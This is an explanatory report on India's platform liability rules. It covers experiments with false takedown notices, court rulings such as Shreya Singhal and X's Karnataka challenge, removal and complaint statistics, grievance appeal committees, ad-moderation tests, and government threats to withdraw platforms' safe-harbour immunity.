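Dara sent three notices to news sites about readers' comments. One comment condemned violence in the campaign for a separate state of Telangana and asked the campaign's leaders several questions, such as how they would share river water. Dara made ten allegations against the comment, including that it was "hateful" and "disparaging", but did not say how it had affected him. About three days later, he found that the site had deleted all 15 comments under the article, including one that only asked whether students were involved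 in the violence.

At the second news site, Dara complained about a comment that welcomed a government proposal to legalise gambling in sports, again citing the ban on content relating to gambling. The site deleted that comment and the next seven, which argued for and against the proposal. Dara then asked for the contact details of all eight commenters. The company replied that it was looking into their names, email addresses, locations and IP addresses, and he did not pursue the request.

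The third news site deleted two comments about Telangana. Dara had posted one of them himself, and it said only that protesting students should not resort to violence. Nobody notified him, as the comment's author, that it had been deleted.

Only a shopping site refused the takedown request outright. Dara had complained, without medical evidence, that a brand of nappies could "harm minors in any way", a phrase from the Rules, because a baby left too long in a wet nappy gets a rash. The company's lawyers called the notice frivolous and threatened to sue him unless he withdrew it.

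### Why the companies gave way

Dara mainly blamed the Rules, including their undefined terms and 36-hour limit. The Rules did not require a company to tell a post's author about a complaint, and they provided no way to restore a post removed by mistake. A complainant needed no proof, and the Rules gave the company no way to recover its legal costs from anyone who abused the process.

The experiment only weakly supports the idea that companies removed content because the deadline left them no time to think. If that were the reason, most removals should have come within 36 hours, but the first search engine took five days to reply and the second took seven to remove the links. The first had time to write a detailed legal argument that it was exempt, and then did not rely on it. The deadline was an obstacle, however, for the second news site, which bought its search results from another company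 and could only pass on a complaint about them.

Vague wording matters more, but it cannot be the whole explanation either, since "harm minors in any way" is very vague and the shopping site still refused. The second news site also refused to remove one of its own articles, which Dara's notice had called "disparaging". It replied that the article was "in no way illegal or disparaging", but it deleted the readers' comments. In both refusals the company was defending something it made money from. Dara concluded that companies ration their lawyers' time by commercial value, as one would expect of a platform that earns a dollar from a post and risks far more by keeping it. The article is weaker evidence than the nappies because the safe harbour covers only other people's content, and Dara later judged that part of the test incorrect.

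All seven companies worked under the same Rules, so the experiment cannot show how much a duty to notify authors would have helped. An older comparison suggests that procedural requirements have some effect. Stanford CIS (2021), a review of research on over-removal by the university's Center for Internet and Society, describes an Oxford test in which researchers posted an out-of-copyright passage by John Stuart Mill and complained about it. A British internet provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked for the formal declarations that US law requires, made under penalty of perjury. The test covered only one company in each country, so it is suggestive at best.

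Dara proposed that platforms stop judging whether posts are legal. A platform would forward each complaint to the post's author and ask whether the author would defend the post in court. If the author agreed, the platform would keep the post up without losing immunity, and the complainant could sue the author. If the author declined or did not answer, the platform would have to remove the post to stay immune. The author would have 36 hours to reply if the post was less than a week old, and 14 days otherwise.

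Letting people keep content online by promising to defend it would have saved the mathematics papers. It would serve the victim of an intimate video badly, because the person who posted the video could keep it online the same way. Another design sends disputes to an independent body. Stanford CIS describes an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which authors paid a deposit to challenge a removal before such a body. An author who won got the deposit back at the platform's expense. Platforms in the experiment removed content less indiscriminately, and more cases ended with the correct decision.

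### How much seven notices can prove

Dara did not choose the companies at random. He withheld their names and his selection criteria to protect their identities, so nobody can check how typical they were or repeat the test on them. Even if the sample had been random, a result of six out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The count of six is also uncertain. Dara later heard, without confirmation, that the portal might have been getting its search results from the second search engine. If so, the portal did refuse, and the links disappeared from it because the search engine had removed them. The count would then be five removals and two refusals.

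He also judged the legality of the content himself, and some of it was more questionable than the nappies. Two of the websites may have broken gambling law, and one of the Telangana comments said that protesting students should be thrashed, which a news site might delete under its own standards. He could not see how the companies made their decisions, so he inferred from the results that they had not examined the notices properly. The Rules were also only a few months old, and five of the seven companies had not yet appointed a grievance officer. The two that had were the shopping site and a company that deleted eight comments.

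The notices were deceptive, and Dara acknowledged that some institutions might consider the method unethical. He defended it by arguing that little research existed and that one of the main criticisms of the Rules was their lack of safeguards against abuse. The deception also hurt people outside the experiment, including the owners of websites that disappeared from search results and the readers whose comments the news sites deleted.

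Even so, the over-removals are hard to dismiss. One company removed a site that offered no gambling, and another deleted 14 comments that nobody had complained about. According to Stanford CIS, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom found something similar in 2004, when it posted a famous nineteenth-century essay with ten internet providers and sent them false copyright complaints. Seven removed the essay. The Indian experiment does not establish how common over-removal was, but it shows that prominent companies would delete lawful speech when a stranger complained without evidence.

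### What *Shreya Singhal* changed

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, decided in March 2015, the Supreme Court struck down the crime of sending "grossly offensive" messages online and interpreted the words "actual knowledge" in Section 79. If a complaint were enough to give a platform actual knowledge, the platform would have to work out who was right, and it would be liable for a mistake only if it kept the post. Deepak (2015), in *India intermediary liability regime a historic opportunity missed by the Supreme Court*, considers platforms unable to do this. The Court avoided the problem by reading actual knowledge to mean knowledge of a court order to remove the material. According to WILMAP's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*, a platform stays immune unless it disobeys an order, so it can refuse a private request without losing immunity.

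Under this reading, the search engine could have ignored the gambling notice. Dara would have had to persuade a judge that the pages were unlawful, and the judge would presumably have asked which pages he meant. The drawback is that a person with a genuine complaint must also go to court or find an official willing to send a notice.

Since 2021 the rules have restored some of private complainants' leverage through the short deadline for intimate or impersonating posts. This condition is less open to abuse than the 2011 one because the complaint must come from or on behalf of the person shown, and a moderator can often check it by looking at the post. Platforms must also resolve other complaints by a deadline, but rejecting a complaint counts as resolving it.

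The government kept its leverage because Section 79 separately withdraws protection from a platform that ignores an official notification. The Court said notifications, like court orders, must stay within the constitutional grounds for limiting speech, such as public order and defamation, but it did not require a judge to approve them first. Deepak objected at the time that this let the executive decide what was unlawful. A platform that doubts an official notice is therefore in much the same position as the companies in Dara's experiment.

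X, formerly Twitter, challenged such notices in the Karnataka High Court and lost on 24 September 2025. The company argued that Section 79 only grants immunity, and that officials must use Section 69A, which has more safeguards, to have content removed. Gupta (2025), in *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India*, explains that the court declined to follow *Shreya Singhal* because that case concerned the 2011 Rules and the current ones are "materially different". He argues that the ruling turns a condition of immunity into a means of censorship. The court's distinction is open to doubt, because the Supreme Court had interpreted both Section 79 and the Rules, and Parliament has not changed the section since. But *Shreya Singhal* does not clearly help X, since it left government notifications in place. X has appealed.

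### Lawful posts removed since 2015

Removals in India rose steeply in 2026. *Blocked, never told why*, an investigation by Surya and Usmani published in December 2026, reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of that year, up from 28,000 in the first half of 2025 and 41,400 in the second.

Official notices account directly for only a small part of Meta's restrictions. The government's fact-checking unit said authorities flagged 298,000 web addresses to platforms between March and July 2026, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). State governments flagged 244,000 of these, which is the figure in the headline of Mishra's *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (2026). The notices and Meta's restrictions cover slightly different periods, but even if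 every address had been on a Meta service, the total would equal about 5% of Meta's restrictions. Automation may explain the gap, since software can restrict many copies of one flagged video. RSF's *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* cites a report in The Hindu that India is one of a few countries where Meta's services "automatically restrict content, at scale". The government has disputed reports of automated blocking.

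These totals don't show how many of the posts were lawful. The clearest mistake was Meta's restriction of a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressing students. Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party* reports that the restriction lasted a few hours and that Meta then apologised for a technical glitch, which it did not explain.

Journalists and campaigners have documented many cases of political speech:

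- The news site Scroll reported that most people injured by pellet guns in Kashmir had received no compensation after a decade. Instagram restricted its post, while the same post stayed up on Facebook and Threads, as The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* describes.
- X removed a cartoon by Rakesh Ranjan after a directive from a central ministry, according to Newslaundry's *‘Secret censorship’* (2026).
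- The cartoonist Vishal Mishra received four takedown orders in one August over drawings of Modi's foreign travels, according to SFLC.in's *Shrinking Digital Space for Humor, Satire, Parody, Sarcasm, and Irony in India*.
- A researcher told the broadcaster DW of at least 50 documented takedowns of political speech and satire since February 2026.

These posts look lawful, and some almost certainly are. But campaigners and reporters collect the cases that trouble them, so their lists can't be used to estimate an error rate, and no court appears to have ruled on most of the posts. The rules also make errors hard to count, because users often don't learn who asked for a removal or why. Scroll, for example, was told only that Instagram had acted "pursuant to India's IT Rules".

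A Meta employee told reporters that posts the company restricted after receiving notices had not broken its content standards, and that it had to comply or lose its immunity, according to The News Minute. If so, the condition changes what Meta restricts. The posts may still have been unlawful, because Indian law differs from Meta's standards. The same article describes a freelance journalist who received two notices. He said they came from police inspectors, whose senior officers told him they knew nothing about the notices. Since November 2025 the rules have required a rank higher than inspector, so on his account both notices were invalid.

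The government says the flagged material was unlawful, but it gave details only for material flagged by the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a central agency. It says this was mostly financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. It gave no similar breakdown for the addresses sent by state governments, which were the majority. Surya and Usmani cite an analysis by SFLC, a digital rights group, which found that most of the content removed after youth protests in 2026 was political.

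Court orders also cover political material. Meta restricted 41,400 items in the second half of 2025, and it attributed more than 22,000 of these to court orders that local police submitted about AI-generated content depicting local politicians. Many of these items may have been harmful fakes, and others may have been satire. At least a judge had considered the matter, which is the safeguard *Shreya Singhal* relied on for private complaints.

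### Unlawful posts left up

A platform can also fail by leaving unlawful material online after a valid complaint. Dara's experiment could not detect this, because every notice he sent was faulty. Meta's and the government's totals cover only content that platforms restricted or officials flagged. Evidence of this failure is also scarce outside India. Stanford CIS observes that people who care about free expression carried out many of the existing studies, and hopes for more data from groups harmed by unlawful content. Researchers could reverse Dara's experiment by sending platforms valid notices about plainly unlawful posts and recording how many stayed up, but they could hardly post such material themselves.

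The government has roughly estimated how much unlawful content there is. Business Today quotes it as arguing that Meta's users in India post 78,703 items every 68 seconds, and that on average one of them "may not be lawful". But 68 seconds is also the average time between government takedown orders, according to the headline of The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*. The estimate appears to assume one unlawful post for each order, which would mean that officials had missed no unlawful posts.

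## Did the 2021 duties make users safer or produce paperwork?

In 2021 MeitY required large platforms to give Indian users an officer to complain to, answer complaints by set deadlines and publish monthly reports on what they removed. The officers and deadlines seem to have helped some people who complained. The monthly reports have been much less useful, because each company decided for itself what to count and almost none of the figures measure harm. When outside groups tested the platforms in 2024 and 2025, YouTube and Meta approved advertisements that their own rules prohibited, and nearly all the hate speech the groups reported stayed online.

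### What each company counted as a complaint

Devadasan, a researcher at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, compared the reports that platforms published for February and March 2022. Dividing his complaint figures by his estimates of each platform's Indian users gives these rates:

| Platform | Complaints in a month | Indian users | Complaints per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, all complaints | 478 | 329 million | 1.5 |
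| Facebook, complaints about content | 43 | 329 million | 0.13 |
| Twitter | 795 | 23 million | 35 |
| ShareChat | 5,681,213 | 160 million | 35,508 |

On these figures, users of ShareChat, an Indian social network, complained roughly 24,000 times as often as Facebook users. ShareChat may well have had worse content, but not by enough to explain the gap, most of which comes from differences in what each company counted.

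ShareChat collected complaints from reporting tools across its service. Facebook's users can also report a post by clicking on it, but Meta appears to have left those reports out. It counted only complaints that arrived by mail or through a particular form in its help centre. Many of these were not about posts, including 135 from people whose accounts had been hacked and 59 from people who had lost access to a group or page.

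Devadasan also gives Facebook's total as 406 at one point, which seems to be a mistake. The Free Press Journal's *Meta pulls out bad content from FB, Instagram of Indian subcontinent*, which is based on Meta's filing, reports 478 complaints. Meta answered 402 of them by pointing users to tools, such as the one for recovering a hacked account.

Twitter used a third method. In its report for the month to 25 February 2022, Twitter (2022) counted only the content complaints sent to its Indian grievance officer. It left out complaints about account access, verification and its own enforcement decisions, although these made up most of what the officer received. The remaining complaints total 258, and none concerned child sexual exploitation. Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, noticed the same zero in Twitter's figures for November 2021. It suggested that either the complaint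 system was failing or Twitter was removing most such material before anyone complained. People may also have reported such material through the ordinary report button, which Twitter's method did not count.

Snap's figures support the view that the method explains the gap. Snap counted reports made inside its app and, according to the Foundation, listed 57,174 of them for November 2021, far more than Facebook or Twitter listed in the months Devadasan studied.

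Even a company that counts broadly may not be measuring abuse. Google received about 832,000 complaints in the first two years of reporting, but Factly, an Indian data journalism site, calculated that 95% were about copyright, so the total mostly reflects how much copyright owners complain. At WhatsApp, 89% of the complaints in May 2023 were users' appeals against bans on their own accounts.

### The proactivity rate

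Meta also publishes a "proactivity rate", the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. Devadasan uses a small example to show why this rate does not measure accuracy. Suppose 50 of a platform's 100 posts break its rules. Its software flags 49 posts and a user reports one more. The rate is 49 ÷ (49 + 1), or 98%, regardless of how many of the 49 flagged posts broke the rules.

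The calculation does not include the number of posts that broke the rules. The table extends his example to three platforms with the same rate, assuming each removes everything flagged and the user's report was correct.

| Software's 49 removals | Harmless posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up | Proactivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All broke the rules | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 25 broke the rules | 24 | 24 | 98% |
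| None broke the rules | 49 | 49 | 98% |

A platform can also raise its rate by ignoring users. If its software finds 40 bad posts and it acts on ten valid reports from users, its rate is 80%. If it acts on only one of the ten reports, its rate rises to 98%, even though nine more bad posts stay up. The Foundation objects to the measure because it excludes everything Meta did not act on.

The rate can also move sharply without explanation. Meta's figure for bullying and harassment fell from 84.8% in October 2021 to 40.7% in November. Nobody outside the company could tell whether its software had got worse, its users had reported more, or Meta had started acting on more of their reports.

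A more basic problem was that Twitter's Indian report gave only worldwide figures for its own detection, according to a footnote. It listed 30,992 accounts that Twitter had suspended for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and similar content, but did not show how many were in India.

A better measure is how often companies reverse an automated removal after an appeal. Devadasan recommends that they publish this figure, since each reversal is a mistake the company admits. Twitter came closest to this when it disclosed that it had processed 80 appeals against account suspensions and overturned six of the suspensions. This measure has a weakness too, because it misses mistakes that users never appeal.

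Meta already collects much of the data missing from its India reports. Its worldwide *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common hateful content is, how many removals users appealed and how much content Meta restored. In 2025 Meta added worldwide data on the precision of its enforcement, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The stated scope of its *India Monthly Report* (2024) includes only content Meta acted on, proactivity rates, complaints and orders from the appeal committees, and Indian law does not require more.

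### Five years of similar reports

The companies had little reason to improve. By November 2021 the Foundation had read every set of reports since May and found that each company repeated its own format with minor changes. None had reported on the periodic reviews of automated tools that the rules require. Devadasan points out that the rules do not specify who should carry out these reviews, how often, or who should see the results. In *#SocialMediaComplianceWatch*, the Foundation found the same faults in December's reports.

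*Social media platforms under scrutiny* (Bose, 2024) describes a review by the Internet Governance and Policy Project (IGAP) of nine platforms' reports from June 2021 to December 2023. Twitter sorted complaints about content into 13 categories, YouTube into nine and WhatsApp into one, while LinkedIn disclosed none. Twitter listed the web addresses it had "actioned" without explaining what it had done to them. Only Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter, reported its removals in English separately from those in Indian languages, so it is hard to check whether the other platforms neglect users who don't post in English.

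According to BestMediaInfo, IGAP recommended a standard format and more detail about automated removals. The lead author, Rakesh Maheswari, used to run the ministry's cyber laws division, so campaigners were not the only ones making this criticism.

Maynard's *India IT Rules Compliance Reports*, which compiles filings from eight services and runs to 2026, has the same difficulty. Maynard warns readers not to compare figures across its sections. Some figures are exact counts, some are Meta's approximations and some are percentages.

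MeitY could change this without going to Parliament, because the reporting rule lets it specify further information that platforms must publish. Writing a standard format would take some work, because complaints can be counted in different ways. Devadasan cites the American legal scholar Daphne Keller, who asks how to count ten complaints about one post that the platform removes after the first. A company might record ten successful complaints, or one success and nine rejections. Until MeitY sets a standard format, a company can fully meet the condition with figures that nobody can use.

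The government's answers in Parliament also suggest that officials made little use of the reports. Outlook Business' *Social Media Releases First Compliance Report Under New IT Rules* records that the IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, called the first reports "a big step towards transparency" in 2021. A year later, a member of the upper house asked for monthly figures on the accounts and posts that each platform had removed. The government's reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Action Taken Under IT Rules, 2021* (2022), listed only 105 blocking directions from another ministry and noted that large platforms must publish their own data. In 2024 members asked whether large platforms had complied with the new complaint system. The ministry's reply, *Grievance Redressal by Social Media Intermediaries* (2024), described the rules and gave the number of appeals, but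 did not answer the question.

### The appeal committees

The junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said the government had "reluctantly" taken on users' appeals through the Grievance Appellate Committees because the platforms' own system was "broken" (Newslaundry, 2023). The totals below come from the ministry's 2024 reply and from SFLC.in's *The Grievance Appellate Committee*.

| Total up to | Appeals received | Appeals disposed of |
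|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | 1,065 | 937 |
| 8 January 2025 | 2,322 | 2,081 |
| September 2025 | 5,276 | 5,087 |
| 26 November 2025 | 5,989 | 5,815 |

The committees have kept up with their work, and use of them is growing. Lokmat Times' *Safe internet* (2025) reports that by January 2025 the committees had granted relief in 980 appeals, 47% of those they had resolved. If platforms had been handling complaints well, that figure would probably be lower, although people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The same article repeats an official claim of more than 300 appeals a month in the second year. That cannot be right, because even if all 2,322 appeals had arrived in that year, the monthly average would have been below 230.

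One user's experience shows how much an appeal can achieve. In March 2025 a YouTube creator received six copyright strikes at once, and YouTube did not identify the videos. It rejected his reply because he had left out part of his address, and its software blocked him from submitting a corrected one. He and SFLC.in, which took up his case, spent about three months writing to YouTube, including to its grievance officer. On 20 June they appealed to the committees, and four days later YouTube restored the channel with his advertising income intact.

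Nobody outside the government can tell how typical this is, because the committees do not publish their orders. When SFLC.in requested the orders under India's right to information law, the ministry replied that its cyber laws division kept neither the orders nor a list of the platforms involved. The 980 successful appeals might therefore have restored lawful posts, removed harmful ones, or removed lawful ones.

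A religious trust told the Delhi High Court in August 2026 that its complaints about online allegations against it had brought no effective action. In an order that did become public, the Grievance Appellate Committee responded to the trust's appeal by telling the platform to take down the videos and articles within 24 hours, citing the need to balance free expression against the right to reputation.

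The committees also issue few orders compared with the number of complaints that platforms receive. WhatsApp alone received 9,421 appeals against bans in April 2026, and 25 orders from the committees, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies*. One SFLC.in interviewee called the committees underused and costly, and complained that platforms did not honour their orders, yet SFLC.in's own list of the committees' achievements includes "active compliance" by platforms. Published orders would settle whether platforms comply. The committees also cannot help with financial fraud and cybercrime, one of the most common harms, and the Grievance Appellate Committee website sends victims to a police helpline instead.

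### Tests of what the platforms let through

In February and March 2024, shortly before India's general election, the campaign groups Access Now and Global Witness submitted 48 false election advertisements to YouTube. ThePrint's *YouTube okayed ads with polls disinfo, report finds* (2024) reports that the groups wrote 16 messages, each in English, Hindi and Telugu. One told people to stay at home because disease was spreading and everyone would receive a postal ballot. YouTube prohibits such material but approved all 48 advertisements within a day. The groups withdrew them before anyone could see them.

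Google replied that the advertisements had passed only a first automated check, and that later checks, including human review, would have caught any that broke its policies. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a measure of what voters saw, but it doesn't explain why the same first check performed better elsewhere. Global Witness (2024) describes similar tests in which YouTube rejected election disinformation in Britain and the United States and caught 14 of 16 advertisements in Ireland. YouTube approved every advertisement in Brazil, as it had in India. Language alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Indian set included English versions.

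These tests were small, with only four advertisements per platform in Britain, and they used different messages at different times. Still, YouTube's filter worked better in the United States, where Section 230 lets platforms keep their immunity without taking any precautions. This weakens the case that India's conditions made platforms careful.

Meta did somewhat better than YouTube in India, in a test that used more extreme material. Between 8 and 13 May 2024, during voting, the campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 advertisements with AI-generated images. Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024) reports that Meta approved 14 of them within 24 hours, including calls to kill Muslims and to execute an opposition politician. Meta told Storyboard18, a trade publication, that it reviews advertisements before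 and after they go live, and that it could not comment on these because the researchers had deleted them immediately.

Other researchers have reported real posts to see whether platforms would remove them, almost the reverse of Dara's experiment with faulty notices. *Social Media and Hate Speech in India* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, identifies 259 speeches from 2024 as dangerous, including explicit calls for violence. Of these, 219 were first shared or streamed on social media, three quarters of them on Facebook. By 6 February 2025, Facebook had removed three of the videos the researchers reported, and 98.4% were still up across the platforms. MediaNama describes a later study by the same group, in which platforms removed one of the 187 AI-generated anti-Muslim posts the researchers had flagged.

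The researchers decided which posts broke the platforms' standards, and a moderator or judge might have disagreed about some. According to The Quint, they also tested the platforms' ordinary reporting tools. A formal complaint, which carries a legal deadline, might have brought a better response from the Indian grievance officer. But even if half of the reported videos had been acceptable, the platforms would still have left up nearly all the rest.

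None of these tests covers the automated detection of abuse material that the 2021 rules encouraged. Outsiders could not run such a test without handling illegal images. The platforms might therefore be doing well on the most serious material while failing on incitement and election lies.

Figures on fraud and abuse before and after 2021 would help show whether the duties made users safer, but the available ones are poor. *IT Rules, 2021* (Shreya and Tiwari, 2022) gives 50,035 cybercrime cases for 2021. The news article it cites is from December 2020, so the figure cannot describe the year the duties began. Even accurate figures would count only the cases police recorded, and that number can rise because more people report crimes.

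### The case for the duties

Shreya and Tiwari also provide the best evidence in the duties' favour. In 2022 they gathered the views of 70 people and organisations, 27 of them companies subject to the rules. Several civil society groups and bodies that protect women and children said the fixed deadlines had been very helpful in getting platforms to respond. This finding deserves some weight because an industry association, which had more reason to stress the rules' burden than their benefits, helped produce the study. However, the finding rests on impressions, as nobody measured response times before and after the deadlines were introduced.

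A local officer also helps people who can't use a report button. Twitter, for instance, let people without an account complain to its Indian officer. Someone impersonated on a service they have never joined would otherwise struggle to complain. Some complaints also lead to action. Meta received 1,647 in February 2023, according to exchange4media's *Meta takes off 28 million posts from FB, Insta in India* (2023). The company gave users tools to resolve 585 of these and acted on 379 of the other 1,062, or about 36%.

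The largest numbers are for WhatsApp's account bans. The table combines the Foundation's figures for 2021 with press reports on WhatsApp's later filings from DT Next, Lokmat Times (*WhatsApp bans over 98 lakh accounts in India in June*, 2025) and Republic World.

| Month | Accounts banned in India | Complaints received | Complaints or accounts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 1,759,000 | 602 | 36 |
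| March 2024 | 7,954,000 | 12,782 | 11 |
| June 2025 | More than 9.8 million | 23,596 | 1,001 |
| April 2026 | More than 5.4 million | 19,189 | 486 |

Bans on this scale probably stop some fraud and spam, and few result from complaints to the grievance officer. But the number of bans has the same weakness as the number of removals. It rises if WhatsApp gets better at finding abusers, but also if there are more abusers, banned users keep opening new accounts, or the software makes more mistakes. The last column is just as hard to interpret, because WhatsApp counts a complaint as acted on only if it bans or restores an account. IGAP found that WhatsApp does not record its responses to safety complaints as actions.

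India's Attorney General told the Supreme Court in 2026 that WhatsApp had banned about 9,400 accounts linked to "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pose as police or judges and threaten victims with arrest. The Pioneer's *WhatsApp Bans 9,400 Accounts in India Over Digital Arrest Scams* reports that this took 12 weeks from January and involved several government agencies. The figure is far smaller than the monthly totals, but it is more informative because it concerns a specific crime. It came from a case the court had opened on its own initiative, not from a monthly report.

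More than three quarters of the companies in the same study, along with many of the lawyers and other experts consulted, thought the rules might keep new competitors out. They disliked the personal liability of compliance officers and the low threshold for extra duties, which was five million users. That is about 0.64% of India's internet population, by the study's estimate, while Germany set a comparable threshold at 2.7% of its own. Companies also said that a single deadline for all kinds of harmful content was overwhelming.

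### Why the effect is hard to isolate

It is hard to tell what the duties achieved because they reached every large platform at the same time, leaving no similar platforms without them for comparison. The services nearest in size, those with just under five million users, do not have to publish monthly reports, so there is little data to compare.

Comparing each platform with its own past is no easier. The reports began with the duties, so there are no earlier figures in the same form. WhatsApp's first report covered 15 May to 15 June 2021, when it banned about two million accounts. A company is unlikely to build a system that can ban that many accounts in a few weeks, so WhatsApp probably had much of its system before the rules required it to report the results.

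The platforms were also changing worldwide for reasons unrelated to India. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech on its services, and it then used its automated systems more selectively. Nobody could safely attribute a fall in its Indian removals that year, or a rise after 2021, to the Indian rules. Public pressure may also have led to improvements. Global Witness believes that its repeated tests and campaigns persuaded platforms to improve, and a platform that expects bad publicity may act whatever the law requires.

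Some of these difficulties were avoidable. The government could have introduced the duties for different groups of platforms at different dates, or required a year of standard reports before the duties began. Researchers could also have submitted the same test advertisements in India and in a country without such rules, before and after a change in Indian law, to see whether the gap in results narrowed. In February 2026, MeitY could have staggered its shorter takedown deadlines, but it applied them to every platform on the same day.

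## What happens when the government threatens to withdraw immunity?

A platform that breaches the IT Rules faces one general penalty, the loss of its immunity for users' posts. Officials and politicians have threatened large platforms with this loss several times since 2021. The companies have usually responded with a small concession, such as hiring an officer or apologising. No court appears to have held in any of these disputes that a platform had lost its immunity altogether.

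### Twitter's missing officers

MeitY gave large platforms three months from the publication of the 2021 Rules to appoint their three Indian officers. On 26 May, the day the new duties took effect, a Delhi lawyer named Amit Acharya wanted to complain about two tweets. In one, the opposition MP Mahua Moitra mocked the police for going to Twitter's offices after the company labelled a ruling-party document "manipulated media". Acharya could not find a grievance officer's contact details on Twitter's website, so he asked the Delhi High Court to make the company comply with the Rules. Twitter replied that its relationship with him was contractual and that he could not bring this kind of petition.

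Twitter had appointed an interim grievance officer and an interim contact for the police, but both resigned. In an affidavit dated 5 July, the government then listed four failures, which The Leaflet's *Twitter loses immunity as an intermediary for violating the new IT rules* sets out: Twitter had no chief compliance officer, no grievance officer and no police contact, and the Indian address that had been on its website on 29 May was gone. The government told the court that any breach of the rules led to Twitter "losing its immunity". This was the first time the government had officially said so, according to a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2021).

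In the preceding weeks, Indian police had filed at least five cases against Twitter or its staff. Some concerned child sexual abuse material or a disputed map of India on the company's careers page. Police in two states named Twitter's India head, Manish Maheshwari, in complaints. A court protected him from arrest over an accusation that people had used Twitter to spread hate. The state of Uttar Pradesh challenged that protection in the Supreme Court.

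Twitter first tried a partial fix. In July it told the court that it had engaged an interim compliance officer as a "contingent worker" through a contractor, according to BOOM. It was also advertising for a grievance officer and hoped to fill the post within eight weeks. It eventually hired all three officers as employees from 4 August, ten weeks after the deadline and 30 days after the affidavit.

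On 10 August a government lawyer told the court that Twitter now seemed to comply, and the judge asked for that in writing within two weeks, according to NDTV. The government remained wary, saying that "appointments made today should not be withdrawn tomorrow", according to The Quint's *Twitter in Full Compliance With IT Rules, Centre Tells Delhi HC*. The Wire reports that the ministry accepted the appointments in its subsequent affidavit and noted that Twitter had supplied the officers' employment contracts.

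The threat got Twitter to comply, but it is hard to find any change in users' safety. All four failures concerned a missing person or address, not what Twitter removed or left up. Acharya gained someone to complain to, but nobody seems to have compared how quickly Twitter dealt with abuse before, during and after the ten weeks. The police cases raised more serious matters, yet the government accepted three employment contracts as proof that Twitter complied.

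### Who can end immunity

A government statement cannot end a platform's immunity by itself. Section 79 is a defence, so a judge decides whether the company met the conditions for the particular post in dispute. The government made its submission about Twitter in an affidavit in a case about two tweets, and Scroll.in's *Twitter has lost immunity from legal actions* explained at the time that Twitter would lose its protection "if the court accepts" that submission.

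The government can argue that under Rule 7 a platform loses immunity automatically when it breaches the rules, so nobody has to withdraw it. But if the ministry and the platform disagree about whether a breach occurred, only a court can settle it. The Delhi court does not seem to have ruled on the point before Twitter complied. It is therefore unclear whether Twitter could still be liable for posts from those ten weeks, because Rule 7 does not specify whether later compliance restores immunity for them.

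An official statement can do damage long before a judge considers it. Police can open a case without any finding that immunity has gone, as they did against Baazee's chief executive in 2004. Maheshwari needed a court order to avoid arrest. The five cases against Twitter came before the affidavit was public, so it did not cause them. But a ministry that declares a platform's immunity lost gives every police force in the country a reason to think a new case might succeed.

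The ministry soon used the threat again when it ordered Twitter to block content under Section 69A, the separate blocking power. JURIST's *India state high court dismisses Twitter petition against central government blocking orders* (2023) reports that the ministry warned of consequences if Twitter refused, including criminal proceedings against its chief compliance officer and removal of the safe harbour. Twitter had filled the compliance post to settle the 2021 dispute, which gave the ministry an employee in India to threaten. Twitter challenged the orders in July 2022, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the challenge a year later and fined the company five million rupees.

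### The Sahyog portal

Most of the pressure on platforms now comes through individual notices. Officials use Sahyog, a central government portal, to send notices under Section 79(3)(b), which removes a platform's immunity if it leaves unlawful material up after the government has notified it. The three-hour deadline starts when an official sends the platform a post's address and names the law the post supposedly breaks.

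Authorities flagged 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or roughly 1,950 a day. One notice can list many addresses, so the workload is hard to judge. But the October 2025 amendment lets only senior officials send notices, and they can have little time to consider each post unless a great many of them share the work. There are no comparable figures from before the amendment, so it is impossible to tell whether requiring senior officials reduced the number of notices.

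X refused to act on a series of notices and took the dispute to the Karnataka High Court. It argued that officials must use Section 69A, with the procedural safeguards in the 2009 blocking rules. It also argued that the IT Rules went beyond the Act by letting a vast number of ministries and police officers issue demands backed by the threat of lost immunity, and it called Sahyog a "censorship portal".

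Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected all of this in September 2025. According to Gupta's summary, he held that the Act and the rules together form a valid system of due diligence, and that Sahyog is a legitimate administrative tool. He also held that X could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, because that right belongs to citizens and X is a foreign company. He assessed the system before the government restricted who could send notices, so X's complaint about "millions" of potential senders is now partly out of date.

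Both sides have a point about Section 79. It refers to government notifications, so Parliament plainly expected officials to send them. But X's argument that the rules enlarge the government's power is strongest on how much protection a platform could lose by ignoring one. Under the Act, a platform that ignores a notice about a single cartoon risks its protection only for that cartoon, while on the wording of Rule 7 it might also lose its protection for everything else it hosts.

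Gupta objects that the ruling on citizenship leaves out the people most affected, since the users whose posts disappear are mostly Indian citizens with a right to speak. Other challengers avoid the citizenship problem, including the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani, who brought cases in the Bombay High Court, and DigiPub, a foundation for online news publishers, which has joined X in appealing the Karnataka ruling.

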